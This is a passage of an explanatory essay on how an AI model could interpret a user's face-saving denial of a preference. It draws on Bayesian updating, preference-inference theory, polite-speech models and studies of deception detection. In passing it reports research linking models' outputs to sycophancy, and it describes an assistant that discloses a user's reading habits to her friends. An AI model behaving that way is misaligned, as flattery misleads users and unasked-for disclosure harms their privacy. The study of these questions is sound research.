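In Goffman's terms, strangers have no existing picture of the user that a message could spoil. They also can't bring it up with the user in daily life, and on an anonymous account they may not know who wrote it. People who shared accounts with friends and family were especially careful about trivial or embarrassing details, whereas those who shared to split costs worried more about leaking personal data. A user might therefore ask freely for romance novels on an account shared with strangers but leave out their name and job. On a family account,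 they might mention their name and job but avoid asking for the novels.

Dana's invented payoffs give a rough idea of how a later reader might affect her. When she was alone, her reputation had a weight of 0.3 because of the assistant's opinion, and a false denial became her best reply only when that weight passed about 0.83. Suppose that she cares as much about her sister's opinion as about her friends', and let p be the chance that her sister reads the exchange. The weight is then 0.3 + p, so a false denial is her best reply only if p is above about 0.53. The finding that 30 of 36 people had looked at others' chats doesn't mean that p is that high, because someone who looks now and then won't see most messages.

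This also assumes that the sister would believe the denial, which is doubtful if forty requests for romances appear above it. If the denial did nothing for Dana's reputation, its payoff would stay at −3 whatever the weight. The half-admission about planes would then have a higher payoff, even if Dana were certain that her sister would read the exchange. Deleting the conversation would probably serve her better than either. Face-saving denials may therefore be more common when other people are in the room than when someone might read the conversation later.

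The study by Song and colleagues can't confirm this, because they didn't measure how often people disowned a message or told the assistant that it had misjudged them. They recruited survey participants through their own contacts, social media and university communities, and interviewees partly through referrals, so the percentages don't describe account sharers in general. They recruited all the participants in one country, which they describe as collectivist. The data are also self-reported, and people may understate their snooping and their embarrassment, so 30 of 36 is more likely to be too low than too high for this group.

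### Different relationships, different values

People can say different things to friends than they say elsewhere without either version being false. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) built a system that analyses a person's messages to friends, relatives and colleagues. A language model rates each stretch of conversation for ten values, including achievement, security and benevolence, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The system then combines the ratings into a separate profile for each relationship.

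Eighteen people contributed 79 chat logs. To test whether the profiles really differed, the researchers held back some conversations and had a classifier guess which relationship each belonged to from the value ratings alone. It was right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance. The paper correctly describes this as twice the odds of guessing, but the classifier's accuracy was only about 1.6 times chance.

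Before they saw their profiles, participants also said whether they showed more of a given value to one contact than to another. Of the answers that weren't neutral, 71.2% agreed with the system about which contact saw more of the value. The researchers asked only about the largest differences the system had found for each person, so the agreement might not extend to subtler ones.

Some of the variation had little to do with managing an image. One man's messages scored high on achievement in a group devoted to finishing video games quickly, because that was what its members talked about. Another man's messages showed more concern with power and less benevolence in a student project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. Only the project he led needed him to give orders, so he wasn't hiding a domineering side from the other group.

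Koo and colleagues treat no profile as more authentic than another, and Sunstein similarly doubts that the private preference is always the true one. This reasoning applies better to values than to habits. Someone can care about literary seriousness with her friends and about comfort when she is alone. But if she says "I don't read that stuff," she is also making a claim about what she reads, which is true or false regardless of who is listening.

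The system also made mistakes when it lacked context. One participant objected that the model had taken a joke literally when it rated his chats with his mother low on universalism, the value of caring about all people and nature. In another log, threatening religious language came from an inside joke about *The Exorcist*. An assistant that listens to a group of friends could similarly misread their teasing. The study can't show how much the values people express to an assistant would vary, because its participants were mostly young and university-educated, chose which chats to share, and were writing to people.

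### When "that's not me" is true

On a shared account, a user who says "that's not me" may be telling the truth, because someone else may have produced the evidence of the preference. One person Song and colleagues interviewed complained that "you can't tell who did what, and checking feels like surveillance".

Another interviewee shared an account with a mathematician, who had told ChatGPT that he was a university student interested in matrices. After reading this, the interviewee began giving ChatGPT their own name and saying they studied interface design, so that the personalisation would work for them too. Both descriptions were sincere, but the account now stored them as if they came from one person.

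Counting requests doesn't show whether an account has one user or several. Suppose an account contains 60 requests for romances and 40 for thrillers. One person may like both, or Dana may like thrillers while her mother likes romances. In the second case, an assistant that assumes a single user might recommend romantic thrillers to both of them and please neither. If Dana then says she doesn't read romance, she is telling the truth. But if the assistant responds by dropping romance from the account, it will have a more accurate picture of Dana and will stop recommending the books her mother likes.

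Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues (2026), in *AFA*, call this "persona confusion" and tested a remedy for shared voice assistants. Their system identifies the speaker by voice and keeps a separate profile and history for each person. In the test, pairs of invented users took turns asking questions, for 300 turns in total. When the system pooled everyone's history, 35.7% of its replies counted as fitting the right user. With separate histories and continually updated profiles, 61.3% did.

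The lower figure is below the 50% that random guessing would score, and the researchers conclude that the pooled system drifted towards the wrong person. But bland replies also lower the score, because the measure compares each reply with a model answer already tailored to the right user. Suppose the model answer scores 0.5 for similarity to Dana's profile and 0.2 for similarity to her mother's, while a bland reply scores 0.3 and 0.2. The bland reply scores lower than the model answer for Dana and the same for her mother, so it counts as fitting her mother, although nothing in it is about either of them.

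Some replies were confused, however. When a rock fan asked about clothes, the system mentioned pastel hair colours and floral make-up, drawing on the other user's earlier conversation about dyeing hair for Easter. The voice recognition test was also easier than a real household, where relatives may sound alike, a television may be on, and children may shout over one another. It used five synthetic voices, which the system identified correctly every time.

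Commercial smart speakers have had voice profiles for years. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) explains that these profiles let a device tell household members apart and give each one personal results. According to the manufacturers, the device treats anyone without a profile as a guest and gives them no personal results. A similar voice or a recording can fool the system. Owners may not think much about this, since participants in *Studying Breakdowns in Interactions with Smart Speakers* (2019) felt fairly comfortable sharing their devices with household members and visitors.

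Current models seem fairly good at telling people apart when information is labeled with the right name. In a second experiment with the invented pairs in the virtual room, Al-Ratrout and colleagues had one person ask the agent about the other, for example what Robin likes to do in her free time. When the agent had both people's profiles, one model never attributed a fact to the wrong person, and the other did so in only four replies. When it had only the questioner's profile, about 29% of replies mentioned the questioner's traits and none of Robin's. So an assistant that has information only about Dana might attribute her tastes to her sister.

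An assistant can keep two people's profiles apart and still reveal private information from them. With both profiles available, 45.3% of one model's replies about the other person, and 25.9% of a second model's, included something that person hadn't said in the conversation. The assistant at Dana's dinner made the same sort of disclosure. Even if it matched the romances to the right woman, it told her friends something she hadn't told them.

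Shared use also provides an excuse. Dana can blame her sister for the romances, and if the account has no separate profiles, the history won't show who requested them. How well this works depends on who else has access. If only the two of them use the account, Dana's denial implicates her sister, who may object, whereas a denial among six strangers accuses nobody in particular. Voice profiles would make a false excuse harder to sustain, but they could also be wrong. If Dana's sister sounds like her, the smart speaker could record the sister's requests under Dana's name. Dana's truthful denial would then be harder to believe, even though it might be the only sign of the mistake.

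## How much should a denial change the assistant's estimate of what the user wants?

A denial should nearly always lower the assistant's estimate of the probability that the user likes something. The size of the drop depends mainly on how often people who like it would deny it in front of the same audience. The more often they would, the smaller the drop should be.

### The calculation

Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a claim after some evidence comes in. For Dana's denial it is:

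P(likes | denies) = P(likes) × P(denies | likes) / [P(likes) × P(denies | likes) + P(dislikes) × P(denies | dislikes)]

The upright bar means "given that". The terms, with invented values, are:

- P(likes), the prior, is the assistant's estimate before Dana speaks. Months of requests have brought it to 0.8, so P(dislikes) is 0.2.
- P(denies | dislikes) is the chance that she would say "I don't read that stuff" if she disliked romance novels. It is 0.98, which leaves a little room for people who shrug or play along.
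- P(denies | likes) is the chance that she would say it if she liked them. Call this the false denial rate. Suppose it is 60% in front of friends and 10% when she is alone.
- P(likes | denies), the posterior, is the estimate the assistant should hold afterwards.

It is easier to follow with a crowd. Imagine 1,000 users with Dana's history, of whom 800 like romance and 200 don't.

| | Denials from the 800 who like it | Denials from the 200 who don't | Share of deniers who like it |
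|---|---|---|---|
| In front of friends | 480 | 196 | 480 / 676 ≈ 0.71 |
| Alone | 80 | 196 | 80 / 276 ≈ 0.29 |

So the same sentence lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.71 at dinner, and to 0.29 when Dana is alone. The assistant should still think she probably likes the books after the dinner denial, but that she probably doesn't after the private one.

An admission is much stronger evidence than a denial in front of friends. Of the 324 people who don't deny at dinner that they like romance, 320 (about 99%) do like it.

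The assistant would be wrong to treat Dana's denial as evidence that Dana likes romance. The denial would raise the estimate above 0.8 only if people who like romance denied it more than 98% of the time. Even if all of them denied it, the estimate would reach only 0.803.

How much a repeated denial counts depends on when the user repeats it and who is listening. If Dana says it again ten minutes later to the same friends, she is mostly staying consistent with what she already told them, and the estimate should hardly move. If she says it again the next morning, alone, that is closer to new evidence. At the private rate of 10%, it lowers the estimate from 0.71 to 0.20.

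### A rate that nobody has measured

The false denial rate is the least certain input to this estimate. Studies of computer interviewers and chatbots suggest that the rate is lower when people are alone with a machine, but they don't give a figure for romance novels at a dinner party. If the assistant knows only that the rate at dinner is between 10% and 90%, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.79. The assistant should believe her if the estimate is 0.29, but her denial should change almost nothing if it is 0.79.

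The other inputs affect the estimate less in the dinner example. If only 80% of people who dislike romance denied liking it, the estimate would rise from 0.71 to 0.75.

The assistant could treat every rate between 10% and 90% as equally likely. This amounts to using the average, 50%, and gives an estimate of 0.67, which is reasonable to act on if the assistant has to act. But treating the rates as equally likely is itself a guess, so the estimate is less precise than it looks.

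A shared account weakens the prior as well. If the requests are equally likely to be Dana's or someone else's, and 20% of people in general like romance, the prior is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A denial in front of friends lowers it to about 0.38. The denial also raises, from 50% to about 57%, the chance that someone else made the requests.

This assumes that sharing the account does not change the false denial rate. That may be wrong, because a sister who uses the same speaker is a convenient excuse. If the excuse raised the rate to 90%, the estimate would be 0.48, barely below its starting value.

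### Watching for longer doesn't settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an assistant can't learn the false denial rate from observation alone, however long it observes Dana.

They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, is what she wants. The planner, p, is everything that turns wants into actions, including her habits, mistakes and biases. Together they produce her policy, π, which is what she does in every situation:

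p(R) = π

An observer sees only the person's policy π and has to infer the planner p and the reward function R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly and can predict whatever the person will do next. Even so, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The planner that ignores R and always outputs π is enough to prove this.

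Suppose Dana asks for romances when alone and denies it in company. All of these descriptions fit everything she does:

| What Dana wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Romance novels, and her friends' good opinion | Fairly sensibly |
| The exact opposite of both | Perversely, always choosing what she wants least |
| Nothing at all | By rote |
| To do precisely what she does, in each situation | Perfectly |

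Most people would reject the last three descriptions at once, naturally citing the first one's simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann found that simplicity does not justify this choice. They measured a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the sensible Dana into the perverse one takes little more than two minus signs, so their programs are about equally long. The rote description is close to the shortest possible, since it needs only a list of her behaviour. They also argue, without proof, that the description people find reasonable is longer than the silly ones, because it has to include all the particular ways humans are irrational.

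The false denial rate, P(denies | likes), is part of the planner because it describes how a person who likes romance behaves when friends are listening. The assistant needs a value for this rate to apply Bayes' rule, so it must first have some view about which planners are likely.

One of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples is close to Dana's case. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob bets with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are so strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he is so confident. Her call fits either of these opposite wants, just as "I don't read that stuff" does. It would help to see how Alice reached her decision, or to watch her play a hand when she knows what Bob holds. But Armstrong and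 Mindermann point out that anyone who interprets another person's behaviour is already making many assumptions.

### Assumptions that would help

People guess each other's tastes all day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share some beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them. Four would be useful here:

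- When people are alone and little is at stake, they mostly choose what they like. This fails if Dana is ordering for her mother.
- Company changes what people say much more than it changes what they like. Sunstein's objection to the idea of a "true" private preference counts against this one.
- People shade their answers towards what the company approves of, and seldom away from it. The assistant then has to know what the company approves of, and in some circles it is Proust that needs hiding.
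- Dana denies things about as often as other people in her position.

With all four, the assistant could estimate the missing false denial rate. Suppose private choices suggest 800 of 1,000 similar users like romance, and 676 of the 1,000 denied liking it when friends were there. About 196 of those denials would have come from the 200 users who dislike romance. The other 480 must have come from the 800 who like it, so the false denial rate is 60%.

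The calculation needs every one of its assumptions. Without the one about private choices, for example, nobody knows that the figure is 800. An assistant can still guess what the user wants, but the theorem means that its guess depends partly on assumptions somebody chose. The last of the four is probably the weakest, since some people would admit to anything and others would deny even harmless facts about themselves.

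### Where a false denial rate might come from

Another approach is to start from a theory of how people choose their words. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, built one for a familiar problem: Bob has recited a poem, it was bad, and he asks Ann what she thought. Ann's true opinion, s, is a score from zero to three hearts. She picks words, w, according to this rule:

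Chance of saying w ∝ exp(α × U(w))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". U(w) is how well the words serve her overall, and α is how reliably she picks the best ones. At α = 0 she chooses at random. Her overall score for a phrase is a weighted sum:

U(w) = ω₁ × I(w) + ω₂ × K(w) + ω₃ × P(w) − C(w)

- I(w) = ln Pr(s | w) is informing. It is higher when the words lead Bob to give more probability to her true opinion.
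- K(w) = E[V(s) | w] is kindness. It is the number of hearts that Bob will, on average, think he got. As *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) notes, a term like this encourages white lies.
- P(w) = ln Pr(φ | w) is self-presentation. Here φ is the mix of honesty and kindness that Ann wants Bob to see in her, from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all honesty).
- C(w) is the small cost of using more words.

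Bob, meanwhile, knows that Ann may be being nice. He works out her opinion and her motives together:

Pr(s, φ | w) ∝ Pr(w | s, φ) × Pr(s) × Pr(φ)

This is Bayes' rule again, with the motive added as a second unknown. To get Pr(w | s, φ), Bob imagines a simpler Ann who cares only about informing and kindness, in the proportions φ and 1 − φ, and who expects him to take her literally:

Pr(w | s, φ) ∝ exp(α × [φ × ln Pr₀(s | w) + (1 − φ) × E₀[V(s) | w] − C(w)])

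The small zeros mark the beliefs of a listener who takes every word at face value. If Ann says "terrible", Bob can easily infer that the poem was bad, because kindness can't explain her answer. If she says "amazing", either the poem was good or she is sparing his feelings. An assistant faces the same asymmetry with Dana. If she admits to a preference, she probably has it, but if she denies one, she may either lack it or be saving face.

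Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people in the United States. Each read 12 scenarios that stated whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind, or both, then chose what the speaker would say by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the work was bad and the speaker wanted to be both, people tended to choose phrases such as "It wasn't terrible", which are vague enough to be gentle without being plainly false.

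Nobody had asked the participants to think about self-presentation, but the model had to include it to fit their choices well. The full model accounted for 97% of the variance in those choices. A version without kindness accounted for 96%, but a test that penalises unnecessary flexibility favoured the full model by more than 50,000 to 1. A version with only informing accounted for 83%, and one with only kindness accounted for 22%.

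The fitted weight on self-presentation was the largest of the three under every instruction, from 0.44 when the goal was to be kind to 0.62 when it was to inform. The weights don't directly measure importance, because kindness is measured in hearts and the other two goals in log probabilities. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later fitted the same equations to language models' answers.

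Ann is judging someone else's poem, though, while Dana is describing her own taste. To cover Dana, the self-presentation term would have to measure how firmly her friends believe she reads serious novels. Yoon and colleagues didn't test anything like that, but their rule for choosing words can still be used to calculate how often Dana would give each reply from her invented payoffs. If she likes romance, her payoffs at dinner were −1 for admitting it, 0 for half-admitting it and 1 for denying it. Alone, with reputation counting for 0.3 of its dinner weight, they were 3.2, 1.4 and −1.8.

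| α | False denial rate, friends | Estimate after denial | False denial rate, alone | Estimate after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 0.67 | 5.5% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.73 | 0.6% | 0.02 |

The dinner figures are close to the 60% and 0.71 assumed earlier. The private rates are lower than 10% because these payoffs leave out forgetfulness, annoyance at the assistant, and the possibility that the sister might scroll through the history. Those factors have little to do with saving face, but they are the main reasons to keep the private rate as high as 10%.

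The results on "It wasn't terrible" also suggest that the wording of a denial could carry information. A person who likes romance and would rather not lie may say "I'm not a big romance reader" instead of "I don't read that stuff". Suppose that, in front of friends, 40% of people who like romance give the hedged denial and 20% give the flat one, compared with 20% and 78% of people who dislike it. A flat denial then lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.51, and a hedged one raises it to 0.89. But people who dislike romance may also hedge to avoid insulting a friend who loves it. If they hedged as often as people who like it, a hedged denial would leave the estimate at 0.8.

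### How well do people discount what others say?

Two sets of experiments suggest that human listeners are a poor example for an assistant to follow, even though they constantly have to judge how much weight to give a denial.

Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Inference from Biased Polls*, asked students at the University of Arkansas about eight actions, such as giving $1 to St. Jude Children's Hospital, giving $1 to a political campaign, or stealing $1 from another participant. For 91 students the choices were real and could cost them money. Another 96 only said what they would do. Of the students who only said what they would do, 75% said they would give to St. Jude, but 62% of those making real choices gave.

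Their simple model of such answers contains something very like a false denial rate. For an action that people look down on:

H = (1 − θ) × IC

IC is the share of people who do something when the choice is real, H is the share who say they would, and θ is the share who misreport. About 25.3% of students stole the dollar and 19.8% said they would, so θ is about 0.22. When the dollar came out of a planned donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, the shares were 12.1% and 6.3%, so θ is about 0.48. These figures are rough, since only 11 students took the charity's dollar. But if the rate can differ this much between two kinds of petty theft in an anonymous online survey, a rate taken from another embarrassing topic won't be much use for romance novels.

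Brownback and colleagues then paid 271 people to predict how many students had really chosen each action. The predictors made a guess, saw the answers of ten randomly chosen students from one of the two groups, and guessed again. They trusted claims less than real choices. When an action's share of the ten answers was 10 percentage points higher, predictors raised their guesses by about 7.2 points if the answers were real choices and 5.5 if they were claims. In the preregistered analysis, the gap was smaller, at 6.7 against 5.9.

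However, their scepticism didn't match the actual bias. They were right to discount claims that made people look better than expected, but they should also have given extra weight to claims that made people look worse than expected, since few people lie to look bad. They didn't do this. They also didn't discount more where people exaggerated more. For St. Jude, where the exaggeration was greatest, they didn't discount at all.

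People could tell which answers were suspect. A separate group of 39 students rated how good or bad each action looked, and their ratings predicted the exaggeration fairly well. The predictors didn't apply that sort of knowledge. Those who saw claims would have done better to repeat the share they saw, which was off by 12.2 points on average, than to make their own second guesses, which were off by 13.9.

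An assistant that discounted every denial equally would make a similar mistake. If it assumed a false denial rate of 35% everywhere, halfway between the 60% at dinner and the 10% alone in the kitchen, its estimate would be 0.59 in both settings. That is too low for the dinner and about twice the correct figure for the kitchen.

Even a discount suited to the setting may not be enough, because people differ in how much they care about social esteem. In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2024) models people as weighing esteem against the discomfort of misstating their views, much as in Kuran's work on preference falsification. If everyone cares equally about esteem, everyone may exaggerate by a similar amount, and a listener who knows the amount can subtract it. If some care a lot and others hardly at all, the listener can't tell a candid person from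 a conformist who says the same thing. Braghieri calls this scrambling. It differs from pooling, where people with different views all give the same safe answer.

Scrambling gives the range from 0.29 to 0.79 a different meaning. Romance readers at dinner might deny their taste 50% of the time on average, with some denying it 10% of the time and others 90%. An assistant that knew the average exactly would still be unsure which kind of reader Dana was.

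Braghieri's experiment suggests that it matters whether other people will see the answers. In three waves between 2019 and 2023, 1,699 students at two University of California campuses rated their agreement, from 0 to 10, with statements on subjects such as Confederate statues and reparations for slavery. Braghieri promised some of them complete anonymity. He told the others that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers, and in the last wave he also showed them their names on the screen.

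Public answers moved only slightly towards the view that was more acceptable on campus, by 0.11 to 0.33 points on each of the eight statements common to all three waves. The loss of information was much larger. In *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university, Orlando estimates this loss at 30 to 50%, measured by how much the answers reduce uncertainty about other facts, such as a student's politics. In the last wave, given one student who identified as a Democrat and one who didn't, one could tell which was the Democrat 82% of the time from their private answers and 75% of the time from their public ones. Answering publicly made no significant difference on neutral subjects, such as whether to abolish the penny.

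A small average shift can come with a large loss of information about private views because the students didn't all shift equally. Independents and Republicans moved further than Democrats, so their public answers looked more like everyone else's.

Braghieri also asked 656 other students to estimate the private averages from the public answers. Students tended to take the public answers as genuine if nothing drew their attention to social image. When the question raised social image, they overestimated how much the public answers differed from the private ones. In an earlier version, he showed students two worked examples of how public answers compared with private ones, and their estimates were about right.

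However, the students didn't learn from the examples who was shading their answers. In a 2021 working paper, Braghieri reports that most of them failed to identify political ideology as the main difference, and that they most often predicted, wrongly, that white and male students shaded their answers more than others did. Similarly, an assistant with excellent data on how often people disown romance novels could still misjudge Dana, even if its estimates were right for diners in general.

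## Can language models tell a denial made for show from a sincere one?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Language models have become much better at working out what people in written scenes really mean. But most of those scenes are fictional, and their characters are usually sparing someone's feelings or attacking a rival, not protecting their own image.

Human accuracy is a low standard for comparison. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give about 50%. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

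A verdict from such a judge adds very little information. In the invented example of Dana's dinner, the estimated probability that she likes romance novels was 0.71 after her denial. It should rise only to 0.75 if an average judge at the table thought she was lying, and fall only to 0.68 if the judge believed her. Even these small changes assume that every false denial is a lie, although some people have forgotten what they read.

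Software that analyses text does better. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 3,653 systems and found an average accuracy of 74.4%. Language models that researchers only prompted for a verdict did slightly worse than much simpler statistical methods. The review covers research up to March 2025, so it leaves out recent models.

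That figure probably doesn't apply to Dana. About 42% of the reports concerned fake reviews, which give software far more text to analyze than Dana's "I don't read that stuff". Only 12% used statements whose truth the researchers could verify. Loconte and colleagues call for more work on denials, self-presentation, and personal opinions and feelings, all of which Dana's sentence involves.

### Why context helps more than wording

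Someone who dislikes romance and someone who secretly loves it can deny liking it in the same words. To tell the two apart, a listener needs to know something about the situation and the person.

*Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment unusually close to Dana's case, because the lies were about likes and dislikes. Thirty-two students listed their favourite and least favourite high school courses, then spent 15 minutes watching a clock. Another student told each of them which course to describe and the consequences of each answer. Some could leave at once if they claimed to dislike their favourite course, but had to watch the clock for another 15 minutes if they admitted liking it. Others could leave at once by telling the truth. All 32 gave the answer that let them leave.

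Other people then judged whether the descriptions were lies. Those who saw and heard only the description were right 58% of the time, while those who saw and heard only the instructions were right 97% of the time. In a further experiment, people who watched the instructions and then a silent video of the speaker were right just 76% of the time. Apparently many of them trusted the speaker's face over the instructions, and an assistant with a camera could make the same mistake.

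However, the 97% is higher than an assistant could achieve. The judges did so well only because they could also see from the instructions whether the course was the speaker's favourite. All sixteen students with a reason to claim dislike did so, although eight of them were describing their favourite course. Someone who knew about the clock but not about the lists would have had to guess which denials were sincere. Knowing the incentive helps a listener judge how far to discount a denial, but working out what the person likes takes other evidence.

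Dana's assistant may have evidence of both kinds, since it might know that she has company and it has months of her requests. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, recommends judging what people say against its context and ignoring how nervous or confident they seem. He notes that an honest autistic person may come across as deceptive. He counts the rest of the conversation, the situation, and the speaker's background, quirks and culture as context. According to Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015), students' accuracy at detecting lies rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews they watched concerned issues on their own campus. Dana's assistant may know more than her friends do about what she asks for, but it may not know that they spent the past hour laughing at airport fiction.

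Context can also change how suspicious a model is without making it better at telling liars from honest people. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, had an older Google model, gemini-1.5-flash, judge whether people were lying. It did best on statements about people's feelings towards their friends, where it was right 57.7% of the time and tended to believe the speaker. In interrogations about cheating, it judged more than three quarters of the interviewees to be lying. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, reports that in one of the experiments the model recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. Because it called honest statements lies almost as often as it did actual lies, its accusations were almost no help in identifying liars.

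### White lies in 2025

To interpret Dana's denial, an assistant needs some theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, including what they believe about each other. Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TactfulToM* with 100 conversations containing white lies. In one type of scenario, someone turns down an invitation by claiming to have a dinner reservation. Characters leave and return, so some of them learn the truth while the target hears only the lie.

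The researchers asked nine models whether the statement was true, why the speaker made it, and which characters could have seen through it. On a sample of 15 of the 100 question sets, 12 people scored above 85% on every task. Even the best models scored below 50% when they had both to recognise that the statement was false and to explain the considerate motive behind it.

The models relied heavily on contradictions to recognise the false statement. In some conversations, a character said outright that there was no reservation. In others, the truth was vaguer (the speaker hadn't decided what to do that evening) or was never mentioned. The table shows how often two models recognised the false statement.

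| What the conversation revealed | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| A truth that contradicted the lie | 79% | 79% |
| A vaguer truth | 70% | 52% |
| No truth, only the motive | 61% | 35% |

Dana's dinner is closest to the last row, because nobody there says what she really reads. Her assistant has her past requests, but they don't settle the question.

When no truth was available, DeepSeek-V3 still chose the right motive for 65% of the lies, but identified only 35% of them as false. In at least 30% of these conversations, then, it identified the speaker's motive but not the lie. An assistant could likewise be right about Dana's motive without being able to tell what she reads.

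Multiple-choice questions overstated how well the models recognized motives. DeepSeek-V3 picked the right motive from a list 75% of the time, but when it had to explain the motive in its own words, it was right only 26% to 36% of the time, depending on the scoring method. The second task is closer to a real conversation, where an assistant has no list to choose from.

### Mock politeness in 2026

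Newer models do considerably better on a different test. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ZhenhuanBench, built from the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*, in which characters often insult one another politely. In one scene, a consort congratulates a newly pregnant rival on conceiving within a few days. Everyone knows that the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the compliment suggests that the child isn't his. The Empress recognizes the insult, while a less perceptive consort takes it as praise.

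The researchers tested models on 791 questions of four kinds, taking the correct answers from 47 hours of commentary by an analyst of the series. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had the highest overall score.

| What the model had to do | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what the speaker really intends | 52.3% | 73.2% | 25% |
| Choose what a named listener privately concludes | 51.7% | 79.6% | 25% |
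| Describe every listener's reaction | 49.5% | 58.4% | – |
| Classify the line as genuinely polite, mock-polite or openly rude | 59.4% | 89.6% | 33% |
| Overall | 52.3% | 73.5% | – |

The classification result is encouraging because the questions included genuinely polite remarks, so a model that labelled every remark as covertly hostile would have scored badly. The smallest gain was in describing each listener's reaction. This matters for Dana's denial, which may convince one friend but not another who remembers the paperbacks on the stairs. But another language model scored those descriptions against the analyst's interpretation, so a model could lose marks for a sensible reading that the analyst didn't share. The scores also varied with the model doing the scoring.

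More reasoning didn't reliably help. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose from 58.4% with reasoning off to 68.4% at the highest setting, but Qwen3.8-Max did best with reasoning off. A textbook definition of mock politeness lowered the scores of all three models that received one, by 4.6 to 15.8 percentage points (GPT-6 Astra did not receive one). The definition may have led models to look for mock politeness where there was none. If so, an assistant that has just read a definition of "performative denial" might mistake ordinary disagreement for it.

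Short excerpts from the analyst's commentary helped a great deal, raising one model, Gemma-4-31B, from 65.7% to 85.2%. But these excerpts explained what the speaker meant and how the listeners understood it, which is close to giving the answer. The equivalent for Dana's assistant would be a private remark from Dana the next morning about why she had said it.

Some of the high scores may also depend on the models' familiarity with the drama. When Kang and colleagues changed the characters' names but kept the dialogue and relationships, Qwen3.8-Max's score fell from 67.9% to 58.2%. Models have no comparable background knowledge about Dana's friends.

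### Whether models reason about the speaker

A model could score well on these tests by recognising familiar kinds of scene. Reasoning about why the speaker would choose these words would be more useful for judging a new denial. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used Moore's paradox to look for this kind of reasoning.

Moore's paradox concerns sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true, yet the sentence sounds absurd because people who assert something normally imply that they believe it. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud. So a model has to consider what the speaker is doing with the words as well as what they mean. The same is true of a denial, which may be a report, an instruction or a show for friends.

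Zheng and colleagues gave 12 models sentences of this type, spoken by someone called Robin, and asked whether what she said made sense. Most models distinguished asserting from reading aloud. When Robin read the first half from a worksheet and added the second half as her own comment, the share of "yes" answers rose on average by 53 percentage points with reasoning on and by 40 points with it off. For an ordinary sentence, the same change raised the share by only 6 points with reasoning on and 15 points with it off.

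However, the models didn't seem to reach these answers by reasoning about Robin. The researchers asked them what she would likely say in each of 12 situations, and separately asked which situations could explain the paradoxical sentence. The two sets of answers often conflicted. Depending on the model family, the models later accepted as explanations 2% to 34% of the situations in which they had predicted Robin wouldn't say the sentence. With reasoning on, this rose to 27–58%.

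In Dana's case, a model with the same inconsistency might predict that a secret romance reader would laugh and change the subject at dinner, then infer from Dana's flat denial that she is a secret romance reader. The inference doesn't follow from the prediction, so it is hard to trust even if it is right.

The models' written reasoning suggests that many were recalling a rule. Moore's name appeared in more than 89% of some models' reasoning. A dinner-table denial has no famous paradox associated with it, so there may be no rule to recall. But written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer, and the study tested mostly small, openly available models, so larger commercial ones may behave differently.

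Murthy and colleagues tested a related ability, predicting what a speaker with given motives would say. They gave models the situations from the earlier research on polite speech, in which someone has to comment on a friend's cake or poem, and asked them to choose the comment. Some prompts also told the models to be informative, to make the other person feel good, or both.

The models' comments changed in the expected directions, but much more sharply than those of people with the same goals. The weight the models gave to being informative varied with the instructions much as it does in people, but the weights on kindness and self-presentation did not follow the human pattern. Self-presentation is the motive that matters most for Dana. When told to make someone feel good, the models put a lot of weight on self-presentation and little on being informative or kind, which Murthy and colleagues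 link to sycophancy.

An assistant could use such predictions to estimate the false denial rate, but if the predictions were exaggerated, it would discount denials too much. Murthy and colleagues tested models such as ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and newer models may predict people better.

### What these tests leave out

In TactfulToM and ZhenhuanBench, the model reads a scene it isn't part of and answers questions about the characters. Dana's assistant is part of the scene, because it made the embarrassing suggestion. It also has to decide for itself that a remark needs interpreting, whereas a test question points to the relevant line.

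Denials in fiction are also easier to judge than denials in real life, because the writer decides whether a character really has a dinner reservation and an analyst can study a line of dialogue for as long as she likes. A model that agrees with the analyst can follow an expert reading of a drama, but this doesn't show that it would be right about a real person whose motives nobody has recorded.

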